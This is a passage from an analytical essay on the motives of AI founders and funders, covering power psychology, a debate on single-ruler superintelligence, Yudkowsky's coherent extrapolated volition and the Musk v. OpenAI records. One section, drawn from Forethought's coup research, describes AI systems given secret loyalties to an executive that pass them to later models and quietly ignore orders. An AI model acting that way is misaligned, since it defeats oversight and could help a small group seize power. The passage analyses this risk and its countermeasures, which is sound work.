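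Tallinn also concedes that his critics have a fair point under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. He says the critics usually assume, wrongly, that AI wouldn't happen, or not nearly as fast, if he didn't invest. In the invented example above, one saver with $10,000 raised the danger by one in a billion. A million such savers who all bought because their own purchases were negligible would raise it by a tenth of a percentage point. If Tallinn, Moskovitz and others like them tend to decide alike, each should count the effect of the whole group.

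The money may also never reach the cause. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to work on AI risk who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022. FTX collapsed that year, and according to Singh the shares were later sold in bankruptcy proceedings, long before they reached their present value.

Even an honest and solvent donor has to choose when to sell her shares. As long as she expects them to grow faster than the need for money, it seems better to wait another year. She could keep waiting for this reason until the transition is over and there is nothing left to fund. Anthropic's early backers now have a public market for their shares, so a shortage of buyers will be a much less convincing reason to wait.

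## Is it a wish to steer the future, or to rule it?

A donor who sells her AI shares gets money to spend on what she values, but no say in what the AI does. Someone who cares mostly about what the future will contain may prefer influence over the AI to the money.

People can want that control for a purpose, because they believe they would use it better than whoever would otherwise have it. This is a wish to *steer*. They can also want it for itself, which is a wish to *rule*. Some enjoy giving orders, while others want admiration or a place in history.

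Three imaginary offers would separate these wants:

| Offer | Wants a certain future | Wants command | Wants a place in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival carries out your whole plan and takes the credit | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| You give the orders for life, in secret, but your plan fails | refuses | accepts | refuses |
| History honours you, but others decide everything and drop your plan | refuses | refuses | accepts |

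In practice nobody makes such offers, and most people have mixed motives anyway. A founder may sincerely want AI to cure every disease and also want to be the one whose AI does it, and he'll only find out which he wanted more if a rival's AI does it first.

### Why sincerity proves little

Asking powerful people about their motives may not help, because people can be wrong about their own motives. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Fred's real motive is that he hates Steve, and his explanation is a rationalization, though he could fully believe it.

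There is an evolutionary argument that people are especially prone to this when they seek power. In the small groups our ancestors lived in, people with power probably had more food, allies and mates, and so more surviving children. To gain power they needed followers. Someone who openly wanted to rule for his own benefit would have attracted few, and someone who hid that motive might have been caught lying. A person who sincerely believed he would lead for everyone's good, but served himself once in charge, would have done better. If people inherit such tendencies, many of us will sincerely believe that things would go better if we ran them.

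This story is plausible but hard to test, and it doesn't show that any particular person is wrong. Some people would lead better than others. But a person's conviction that he is one of them is very weak evidence, even for him. Suppose 10% of the people who seek control of AI would use it better than their rivals. If 95% of that group and 90% of the rest are convinced of their own fitness, learning that someone is convinced raises the chance that he is right from 10% to about 10.5%.

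Yudkowsky is wary of even small-scale steering for this reason. He thinks that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, a helpful person shouldn't act on a guess about what the friend "really" wants. In his view, people guess badly, and their evolved urge to interfere in other people's lives for their own good is too strong.

### What people want from power

Psychologists have studied what ordinary people hope to get from power. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two things that a powerful position can offer: *influence*, or control over what other people do, and *autonomy*, or freedom from other people's control.

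Nine studies across Europe, the United States and India examined whether people want power for autonomy or for influence. Some compared people who already experienced power differently, and others were experiments. Some of the experiments changed the supposed cause directly instead of only measuring it, which is better evidence that it was the cause. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, while experiencing it as influence didn't predict wanting it. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied the desire for power.

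In a related 2011 paper, *Power and Choice*, Inesi, Botti and colleagues proposed that power and choice both give people a sense of personal control, so either can substitute for the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *It's All About Control*, people who lack power clamour for choice, while people with plenty of choice strive less for power.

These findings are encouraging for a world of abundance, where people could have much autonomy without commanding anybody. They are harder to apply to the people now competing over AI. A founder with several billion dollars already has about as much freedom from other people as anyone alive. If he were like the average participant, he should have lost interest in power long ago. He may be unusual, as people who reach the top of large organisations may well be, or he may want something that autonomy can't give him.

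A founder may also think a rival's superintelligence threatens his autonomy. Founders who want only to be left alone could then compete for control as hard as people who enjoy dominating others.

In a review of research on how power affects the people who hold it, Guinote describes a framework in which power makes them think, speak and act more readily, especially in areas they consider important. They also focus more clearly on their goals and want them more intensely. On this account, getting power needn't change what someone wants, but he will pursue it with more energy, whether he wants to cure diseases or humiliate his enemies.

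Other psychologists have found that people with power form more superficial impressions of others and are more likely to treat them as objects. They also overestimate their own height and underestimate other people's. Some researchers suspect that control over others does the moral damage, while control over one's own life is harmless or even good for people. Even if they are right, a ruler with a superintelligence would have both kinds of power, in unlimited amounts.

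The people in these studies had far less power than such a ruler would. A volunteer who feels powerful for an afternoon, or a manager with a department, is still constrained by colleagues, laws and a boss. The findings hint at how power changes people, but we can't use them to predict what someone would be like after a century of ruling, because no experiment has given anyone permanent power over everybody.

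### Would secure power make someone better?

In 2026 two writers on AI published an online debate on that question. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising about ten times in response to each other, and still disagreed. Both assumed that one person or a few people controlled a superintelligence that obeyed them.

The more optimistic writer thinks that most people are basically good, meaning only that they wish others more good than ill. He thinks past rulers behaved badly because their power was never secure. Many monarchs knew that their enemies might torture and kill them and their families if they lost their thrones. They also needed their subjects' labour and land, and their advisers flattered them. In his view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and nothing to gain by exploiting anyone. He could make everybody richer than kings just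 by telling the AI to do it.

He could also change his mind. The optimist expects him to spend decades or centuries talking to an honest adviser much smarter than he is, and hearing other people call him a tyrant and a buffoon. Most people would rather be remembered as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy. The optimist therefore puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1% to 10%. But the optimist stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better.

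His opponent expects terrible outcomes. He argues that when rulers have had more power and less accountability, their subjects have usually suffered more. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. A ruler who didn't need people might not hurt them for profit, but he also might not keep them, since he could prefer new creatures of his own design. If he took an interest in people, he could impose his religion or ideology on them, and they couldn't stop him. The AI wouldn't talk him out of it either, because rulers like yes-men and would want a yes-man AI.

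His opponent thinks that having several such rulers would be even worse. The more a ruler spent on ordinary people, the less he would have for competing with the others, so the rulers who cared least about people would tend to win.

Both would rather have no superintelligence, or one that followed human morality in general, than one that obeyed a few people. They disagree about whether control by a few people would be better than control by very many. The optimist fears that if everyone had an AI able to invent new weapons, someone vicious would use those weapons, and that preventing this would require total surveillance, which would concentrate power anyway. His opponent replies that defences improve along with weapons, so if one person's AI designed a virus, another's could find the cure.

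The optimist's fear gives well-meaning people a reason to want sole control of AI, but it also gives ambitious people a respectable excuse. They will like hearing that the power they want would make them better people. Because people believe such things about themselves so easily, ambitious people should check the argument more carefully than anyone else.

### Did cruelty come from fear and want?

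Much of the optimist's case depends on why past rulers were cruel. If they were cruel because they were insecure or short of resources, a ruler who had everything would have no reason to be.

A fair amount of evidence supports this. Leopold wanted rubber from the Congo. Some of the worst treatment of Russian serfs seems to have happened when nobles facing ruin tried to extract more from them, though the optimist says he learned about the period by asking AI models. Dictators have also killed huge numbers of people through ignorance. One Soviet regional chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years. An honest AI adviser might have prevented that.

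Pratto, Lee and colleagues (2011) offer a theory with a similar implication. They argue that power struggles recur in every society because people use power to meet their basic needs. If so, people whose needs are permanently met should have less reason to struggle for power.

But Leopold was a king who had everything he needed and still wanted more. If that counts as scarcity, superintelligence ends scarcity only for people whose wants can be satisfied. A ruler who values each additional galaxy as much as the last, or who wants more than others have, would still lose something by sharing, even if one person can enjoy only so many galaxies alone, as the optimist suggests.

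Leopold's case also doesn't settle which writer is right. He had far more power over the Congolese than over the Belgians, and far more to gain from mistreating the Congolese. Either difference could explain why he treated them worse.

A better test would be how people who are already safe and rich treat those they could help cheaply. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that rich countries are fairly happy to let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little. Neither fear nor poverty can explain that. The optimist can reply that most people give something, and that a tiny share of a superintelligence's output would be enough for everyone. That reply is good where food is concerned, but weaker if a ruler has firm beliefs about how other people should live, because he might spend his whole fortune making them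 live that way.

Readers of the debate also pointed out that many people today are physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them. The optimist agreed that this could trouble a ruler too, but thought it much less dangerous than the fear of torture. He argued that the simplest way to earn people's good opinion is to treat them well, but admitted that a ruler could instead have the AI engineer their admiration.

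Another reader doubted that comfort leads to moral growth, since people often improve only when forced to. He imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks an AI for, and whose mind matures only if he asks for that too. The child might never ask, and an adult ruler might not either, or the ruler might first ask the AI to alter his mind in a way that made him stop wanting to improve. The optimist replies that a ruler only needs to wish people slightly more good than harm and tell the AI to make their lives better, even if he never becomes wise.

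Even if secure power improves people, someone has to win it first, and the contest is dangerous and harsh. The optimist accepts that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse, but thinks the later improvement would usually outweigh this. However, the ruler might make permanent decisions in his first year, while he is still frightened.

 The forecast of 90% or more looks too confident, because several conditions have to hold together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that the ruler isn't a sadist, and a 90% chance each that he becomes truly secure, that he listens to an honest adviser, and that he cares enough to share. The chance that all four hold is about 69%. (Some outcomes might still be good if one condition failed, so this isn't a forecast either.)

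How bad the worst outcomes would be also matters. Suppose an empty world counts as zero and a good outcome as one. If there is a 10% chance of a horrible outcome and the outcome is otherwise good, the gamble has an average value of zero when the horrible outcome is nine times as bad as the good one is good. With a 1% chance, it would have to be 99 times as bad. For someone who thinks endless torture is possible, even the optimist's numbers may not be reassuring.

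### Yudkowsky's case for including everyone

Suppose a laboratory's leaders honestly want to steer towards a good future and know how to make a superintelligence do what they choose. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that they should have it work out what humanity would want, rather than give it their own values.

Yudkowsky starts with a man choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The man asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it's in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew the facts, so in that sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting the man's *volition*. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is, roughly, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were, wherever people's wishes would then agree. The AI would use this extrapolated wish as a starting point, and could replace the whole procedure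 if people turned out to want that.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that the programmers may be wrong about morality. People once considered slavery normal, and later generations may be as horrified by something everybody does today as we are by slavery. Anyone who permanently wrote their own principles into a superintelligence would make their mistakes permanent. Yudkowsky guesses that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

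Yudkowsky also thinks it would be unfair to give the programmers a larger vote than anyone else, because they are ordinary people who happen to have the job. He imagines a man called Dennis who claims that it is only fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky asks other people whether he should listen to Dennis, but he will delete each adviser's own name from their advice before reading it. Since the advisers can't ask for the world themselves, they have no reason to want him to give it to people who do ask.

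Yudkowsky's remaining reason for including everyone is that it leaves people with less to fight over. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a safe superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. They'd like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never agree. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world and to look beyond his present opinions, and he would give them the same advice. If both sides follow it, each has less reason to race or attack the other. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether careful projects would have nothing left to fight over.

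Humanity might not deserve this trust. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people care about being kind, even after the extrapolation. The other 80% could then choose rules that allowed torture, or exclude the 20% from the decision. He accepts this risk and refuses to prevent it in advance, because dictating the result would mean taking over the world after all. He would allow a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the outcome. The programmers could switch the system off, but they could not adjust it until they liked the answer.

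Yudkowsky's proposal also leaves power with the programmers, because he admits that their choice of how to extrapolate people's wishes may have huge effects. His essay doesn't explain how to build what it proposes.

These reasons should matter to someone who wants to steer the future, because they describe ways his own plan might fail, but they won't persuade someone who wants to rule it. If a leader agreed that he might be wrong about morality but still insisted that the AI follow his personal orders permanently, that would be some evidence that he wanted to rule.

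### From winning customers to seizing power

Hadshar points out that nobody can launch a coup, invade a country or even run Amazon without the cooperation of many others, which limits how far anyone can go with a project that most people would find abhorrent. AI workers could remove that limit.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attack. It names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use such systems to stage a coup, and warns that this could happen even in established democracies. A coup would be easier if they made an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, hid loyalties inside AI systems that other people used, or restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group.

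In Hadshar's description of how hidden loyalties might work, the chief executive of an AI company tells its systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which does the same to the generation after it. If the company is far enough ahead, it may become one of the only suppliers to the government and the army, and the executive could one day tell their systems to obey him. It could also be enough for the systems to ignore certain orders, which would be less visible.

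A head of state could act more openly by insisting that government and military AI be loyal to him personally instead of to the constitution. If he later cancelled an election, the systems would still obey him. This would require weak institutions and AI companies that fail to unite in refusing him, but it wouldn't require one company to be far ahead or AI to improve suddenly.

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, distinguishes three scenarios: someone subverts an existing army, someone builds a private army with AI, or an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his power. Even a partly automated army might be enough for a coup. According to Hadshar, coups have sometimes succeeded with a single battalion, because it controlled what people heard and the rest of the army believed the battalion had already won.

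Someone could move towards a coup without deciding to stage one. A founder might start out wanting to make AI safe. He wins customers to fund his research, and sells to the government because he trusts his models more than his rivals'. He keeps his most capable model inside the company because releasing it would be dangerous. He replaces staff with AI to work faster, which also removes people who might have objected or told a journalist. Worried about spies, he has the AI take orders only from him and two colleagues. Then, in a crisis, the government seems about to do something disastrous, and he could stop it.

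Each step has a decent reason, and most are legal. By the end he has the power a would-be dictator would have sought from the start. If he uses it, he will probably think he is saving the country.

Power can also become concentrated without a coup. Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where AI systems run by large technology companies help choose the candidates. Voters have no jobs and support whoever offers the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Almost nobody wants this outcome. But she notes that AI companies are already trying to build AGI first and that the United States is pursuing dominance in AI, so people may bring the outcome about by pursuing their own interests.

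She also worries about who would win. People who seize power may be more likely than others to lack empathy or enjoy cruelty. A chief executive who took over might believe in democracy and give everyone the vote, but she doesn't want that to be the only hope.

The protections that Davidson and colleagues recommend don't depend on knowing anyone's motives. AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced capabilities with several parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. A founder who only wants to steer the future loses some speed and secrecy under such rules, but gains protection from his own mistakes and from whoever succeeds him. Yudkowsky similarly advises people to refrain from taking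 over the world even when it seems like a good idea, which he says takes courage.

In October 2026 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, in the headline's words, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Altman's describing this proposal doesn't mean he favours it. The following month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for preserving individual agency and freedom.

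"People" can mean everyone or only a few. If a superintelligence obeyed one man, a person would still control the future, though hardly in the sense Altman and Brockman describe. Their stated aim would rule this out only if someone other than the company's leaders could check whose orders the system followed.

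## What do founders' records and choices show about their motives?

Greg Brockman wrote about control in private notes in 2017, long before he and Altman published their essay on it. OpenAI's founders were then arguing over who would run the company they wanted to set up. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made some of the notes public, along with many of the founders' emails. Outsiders rarely get to read such private records from an AI laboratory.

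Private records are valuable because most of what founders do in public, such as raising money, fits every motive, and founders choose their public words for effect. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows OpenAI's founders doing this before the company existed. In 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. He wanted it to mention $1 billion of funding, since a much smaller figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. A few weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing all their science was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment, and that they should become less open as AI came closer. The founders may have fully believed in their mission, but announcing it helped them recruit, so they had reason to do so either way.

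Founders' private notes are good evidence of their motives because there is no audience to impress, although people do flatter themselves in diaries. Turning down money is good evidence too, because someone who does so probably wants something else more. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 a year plus a little stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give, so the team wasn't giving up salary in return for a stake in it.

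That shows what they wanted in 2015. By September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had admitted to their co-founders that the thought of a financial return had been driving their decisions.

### How the founders fell out

By the summer of 2017 the founders had realised they would need far more computing power than they had planned. Sutskever thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, but that was still vastly more than donors were providing. Musk, one of the largest donors, was giving $5 million a quarter.

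On 13 July, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, about a meeting with Musk. Musk had said that a nonprofit was right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI (2024) published Brockman's message as part of its defence. A week later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan to stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a company in 2018, and become a government project at some later date.

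So they weren't quarrelling over whether to make money. They were quarrelling over who would own the company and who would run it.

In late August, Zilis wrote down Brockman and Sutskever's concerns. They were happy for Musk to have more control if he gave the company more of his time. Their only non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would ever have absolute control of AGI and that power would be spread out after the first two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

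According to messages from early September, Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the company. OpenAI says he said on a call that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that he wanted full control because going without it had hurt him before, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI made these claims while Musk was suing it. In his own email of 13 September, Musk described his control as temporary.

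Both sides can find support in that email. Musk proposed a board with four directors appointed by an investment round he would dominate, and three seats for the other founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. As the board grew to 12 and perhaps 16 people, his four seats would shrink to a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, they should probably lose.

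However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep newcomers out. Once Musk had filled his four seats, two of his appointees could have held the board at seven and preserved his majority for as long as he liked. Two of the other founders could also have blocked newcomers, but they had less reason to. Musk would therefore have shared power only if he still wanted to when the time came.

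Sutskever and Brockman raised this objection on 20 September, in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, and that he might keep it whatever he intended now. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and argued that it made no sense to guard against that by building a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

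They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk on control earlier because they thought their own shares were good enough and saw no need to worry.

This is probably the most revealing document in the case. Its writers knew the people they were describing, wrote it years before anyone sued, and admitted something embarrassing about themselves. But they were also negotiating with two men they needed, and may have made the admission partly to soften a refusal.

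Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. They could leave to do something on their own or carry on as a nonprofit, but he wouldn't pay for what might turn out to be their start-up until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish, and that he needed ten days to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

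Early in 2018 Musk argued that only Tesla's money could give OpenAI a chance against Google. The other founders didn't want to join Tesla, and he left the board that February. He kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020, which brought his donations to about $38 million.

A desire for money alone doesn't explain Musk's conduct well. He gave OpenAI a large sum with no claim on any profit, and OpenAI says he declined shares in its later for-profit company more than once. In 2019 he asked Altman to state that Musk had no financial interest in the company. But he may have thought he was giving up little by declining the shares, since in December 2018 he had put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically.

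Distrust fits Musk's record better, but his actions in 2017 don't show whether he was driven by distrust or a desire to rule. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, because he believed its philosophy was one mind ruling the world. A man who wanted to rule would also have hated the thought of DeepMind's Hassabis winning, and would also have walked out when his partners refused him control, as Musk did. Accepting a binding date for giving up his majority would have distinguished the two motives.

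### "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Brockman wrote this question in September 2017, while deciding whether to accept Musk's terms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted it in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw), which sent the case to a jury.

Just before it, Brockman had written that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon", and had asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Further on, he wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose", though he thought they might be able to overrule Musk, and "the economics".

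The full entry shows at least two motives. Brockman wanted to be free from someone else's control, which was the kind of power people wanted more of in the psychological studies of power. He also wanted to be very rich. He didn't rank these wishes in the note, and he didn't have to, because rejecting Musk's terms would serve both.

Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why Brockman had been thinking about his own first billion when the nonprofit needed funds. According to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*, Brockman answered that he had been at a "fork in the road", with one path under Musk and another without him. He said he had thought he would feel good with a billion dollars either way, and had been trying to work out which path would make him enthusiastic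 about getting up for work.

Molo asked why, in that case, he hadn't given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman said "blood, sweat and tears" had built OpenAI's achievements and the nonprofit's value since Musk left. Molo repeated the question several times, and the judge remarked that Brockman hadn't really answered it. Brockman denied that his stake breached his duty to humanity and said the company had created the best-resourced nonprofit in history. He also acknowledged that he had never paid the $100,000 he pledged to the nonprofit when it began (Fortune, 2026).

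Taken literally, Brockman's statement meant that a billion dollars would satisfy him and anything more wouldn't affect his choice. His later conduct is weaker evidence against that than Molo implied. A stake can grow from one billion to thirty without its owner doing anything, and people often keep things they would never have fought to get. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and they may bring influence that he wants for his work.

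None of these reasons would have stopped him from signing a promise to give most of the money away later, and he could have kept working as before. He may have thought the nonprofit already had enough, since OpenAI valued its stake at about $200 billion and his $29 billion would have added only about a seventh. But someone fully content with one billion would lose nothing he cares about by promising the rest to that nonprofit or any other cause. He hadn't made such a promise, at least to the nonprofit, which is modest evidence that he wanted more than he said or had never thought it through.

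### How both sides used the notes

Brockman's entries from November 2017 did him more harm in court. He wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a company three months later "then it was a lie". He added that Musk would be right to complain that they hadn't been honest with him. He thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

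Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* that there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders knowingly gave false assurances, then abandoned them to enrich themselves. OpenAI replies that the notes concern a specific demand. Musk wanted the others to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time or recruit each other away. Brockman and Sutskever declined because they thought it would be deceptive to agree and then set up a company without him, so on OpenAI's reading the note records Brockman's decision not to lie.

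The judge thought a jury could read it either way. She pointed out that Brockman and Altman had also assured Musk, outside that negotiation, that they wanted to continue as a nonprofit.

Selective quotation misleads in both directions. Musk's filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic. In fuller notes of the call it cites, he asked how to get from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a company, and stressed that they mustn't lose the "moral high ground". Four months later Brockman called the moral high ground their biggest tool. Men on both sides of the lawsuit valued appearing moral, though they may also have wanted to act morally.

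The law also shaped which records became public. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that donors who dislike how a charity spends their gift can generally do nothing except stop giving, unless the charity lied to them when they gave. Musk's lawyers therefore searched Brockman's files for dishonesty, and OpenAI searched Musk's emails for evidence that he wanted control. Nobody had a legal reason to publish pages in which the founders worried sincerely about humanity, if they wrote any. We also can't read the diaries of founders who were never sued, so we can't tell whether Brockman's private thoughts were unusual for a founder.

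### What the jury decided

In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk asked for the removal of Altman and Brockman and for up to $134 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026). This is consistent with wanting to rescue the charity, since he would have received none of the money, but also with rivalry, since winning would have badly damaged a competitor of his own AI company.

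On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took under two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had filed in August 2024 and said that he had grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. The jurors agreed with OpenAI that he should have known much earlier. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims.

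The jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026), so the verdict doesn't tell us whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission or why they acted as they did. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, and insisted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

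Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, his company xAI was pursuing an appeal there in a separate dispute over trade secrets, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

### A chief executive without shares

Altman has repeatedly said that he owns no equity in OpenAI. This is very unusual for the head of a company worth around a trillion dollars, and people draw opposite conclusions from it about his motives.

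Altman says he has no equity in OpenAI because he doesn't need the money. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did the work because he loved it, and he was already wealthy from earlier investments. Even so, he has apparently passed up a huge sum. The Free Press Journal put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion at the time of the verdict, so even a 1% stake would have been worth about $8.5 billion. As early as June 2015, he proposed to Musk that OpenAI's researchers be paid well in ways unconnected with what they built, to reduce conflicts of interest.

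Sceptics reply that Sam Altman may want power more than money, and that going without shares helped him keep power. Under rules OpenAI announced in 2019, only a minority of directors could own a stake, and only those without a stake could vote when the interests of investors and the mission conflicted. His job has also given him more power than many shareholdings would. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

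Altman may still gain financially from OpenAI through his other investments. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had invested in several companies that do business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, answered that Altman had been open about his investments and had followed the company's rules.

Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI counts against a financial motive, because someone betting on a very large payoff would have asked for some. It doesn't help distinguish a wish to steer AI from a wish to rule, since either would require him to run the company but not to own stock in it. The plan he sent to Musk in 2015 is a little more informative. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that required, five people would decide, and Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other rich men from the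 technology business. Someone who wanted sole command wouldn't have proposed a committee of such strong personalities, though the plan still left the decision to five people rather than to humanity.

### Why Musk wanted more votes at Tesla

In January 2024, when Musk owned about 13% of Tesla, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making it a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build such products elsewhere. In October 2025 he told investors he worried about building a "robot army" and then being ousted. He said he wanted strong influence rather than control, and had said earlier that shareholders should still be able to throw him out if he went crazy.

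The 25% Musk asked for at Tesla is the same figure he named privately in 2017 as the minimum he would be comfortable with, so he evidently didn't invent it to justify a pay deal. At OpenAI, though, the 25% was to come only after a period of majority control, while at Tesla he asked for no more than 25%, at least in public.

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved, with more than three quarters of the votes cast, a package that could bring Musk close to that level over ten years if the company met very ambitious targets. The package could also pay him about $1 trillion, so it is hard to tell whether he wanted the votes or the money. Musk had written that shares with extra votes would suit him just as well, but that he had been told a company couldn't create them after going public. If he was sincere, the votes mattered more to him than the money.

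Someone who feared only that robots would fall into the wrong hands might have asked for independent trustees who could veto dangerous uses. Musk wanted the influence for himself. He may have trusted his own judgment more than any trustee's, and may have been right to, but a person who enjoyed being in charge would have felt the same confidence.

### How ordinary founders choose

AI founders' motives are easier to judge if we know how founders of ordinary companies behave. In *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), the business scholar Noam Wasserman examined 212 American start-ups and found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old. Fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Most of those who stepped down did so under pressure from investors.

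Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) examines how much company value founders give up by keeping control. It uses data on 6,130 American start-ups, including whether a founder was still chief executive, whether founders still controlled the board, and how investors valued the company just before putting in new money. Each kind of control was associated with a valuation about 17% to 22% lower, after adjusting for other differences between the companies.

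If a founder owns a fifth of a company and controls neither the board nor the top job, the company might be worth about $100 million and her shares $20 million. If she keeps both, the company would be worth about $61 million to $69 million and her shares $12 million to $14 million. She can keep a larger percentage by refusing investors, but the company would be worth less.

Wasserman argues that a growing company needs money, skills and contacts that its founder lacks, and the people who can supply them want some control in return. So founders often have to choose between getting rich and staying in charge. Brockman's note about choice and economics raises similar concerns, except that he thought he would lose both under Musk's terms.

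Part of the gap may exist because founders of weaker companies find it easier to keep control, rather than because their control weakens the companies. Investors can demand more control of the most promising companies, and Wasserman found in an earlier study that founders were more likely to lose the top job after a success, such as finishing a product or raising a large round. The average may also be a poor guide to very large companies. Investors let Mark Zuckerberg keep control of Facebook, and they have mostly done very well.

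This research supports limited but useful conclusions about motives. If keeping control usually costs founders money, a founder who insists on it probably cares about something besides money. But fighting to keep control isn't strange if founders often lose it, and it can be explained without a desire for world domination. An ordinary founder of a software company might want to stay in charge out of pride, love of the product or fear that professional managers will ruin it. Founders of AI laboratories have all these reasons as well as the grander ones.

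### The people who never became leaders

Everyone discussed so far chose to compete. People who had the ability and connections to compete but decided against it don't run laboratories, own stakes in them or appear in court records. Wei Dai's decision to turn down shares in Anthropic is known only because he wrote about it.

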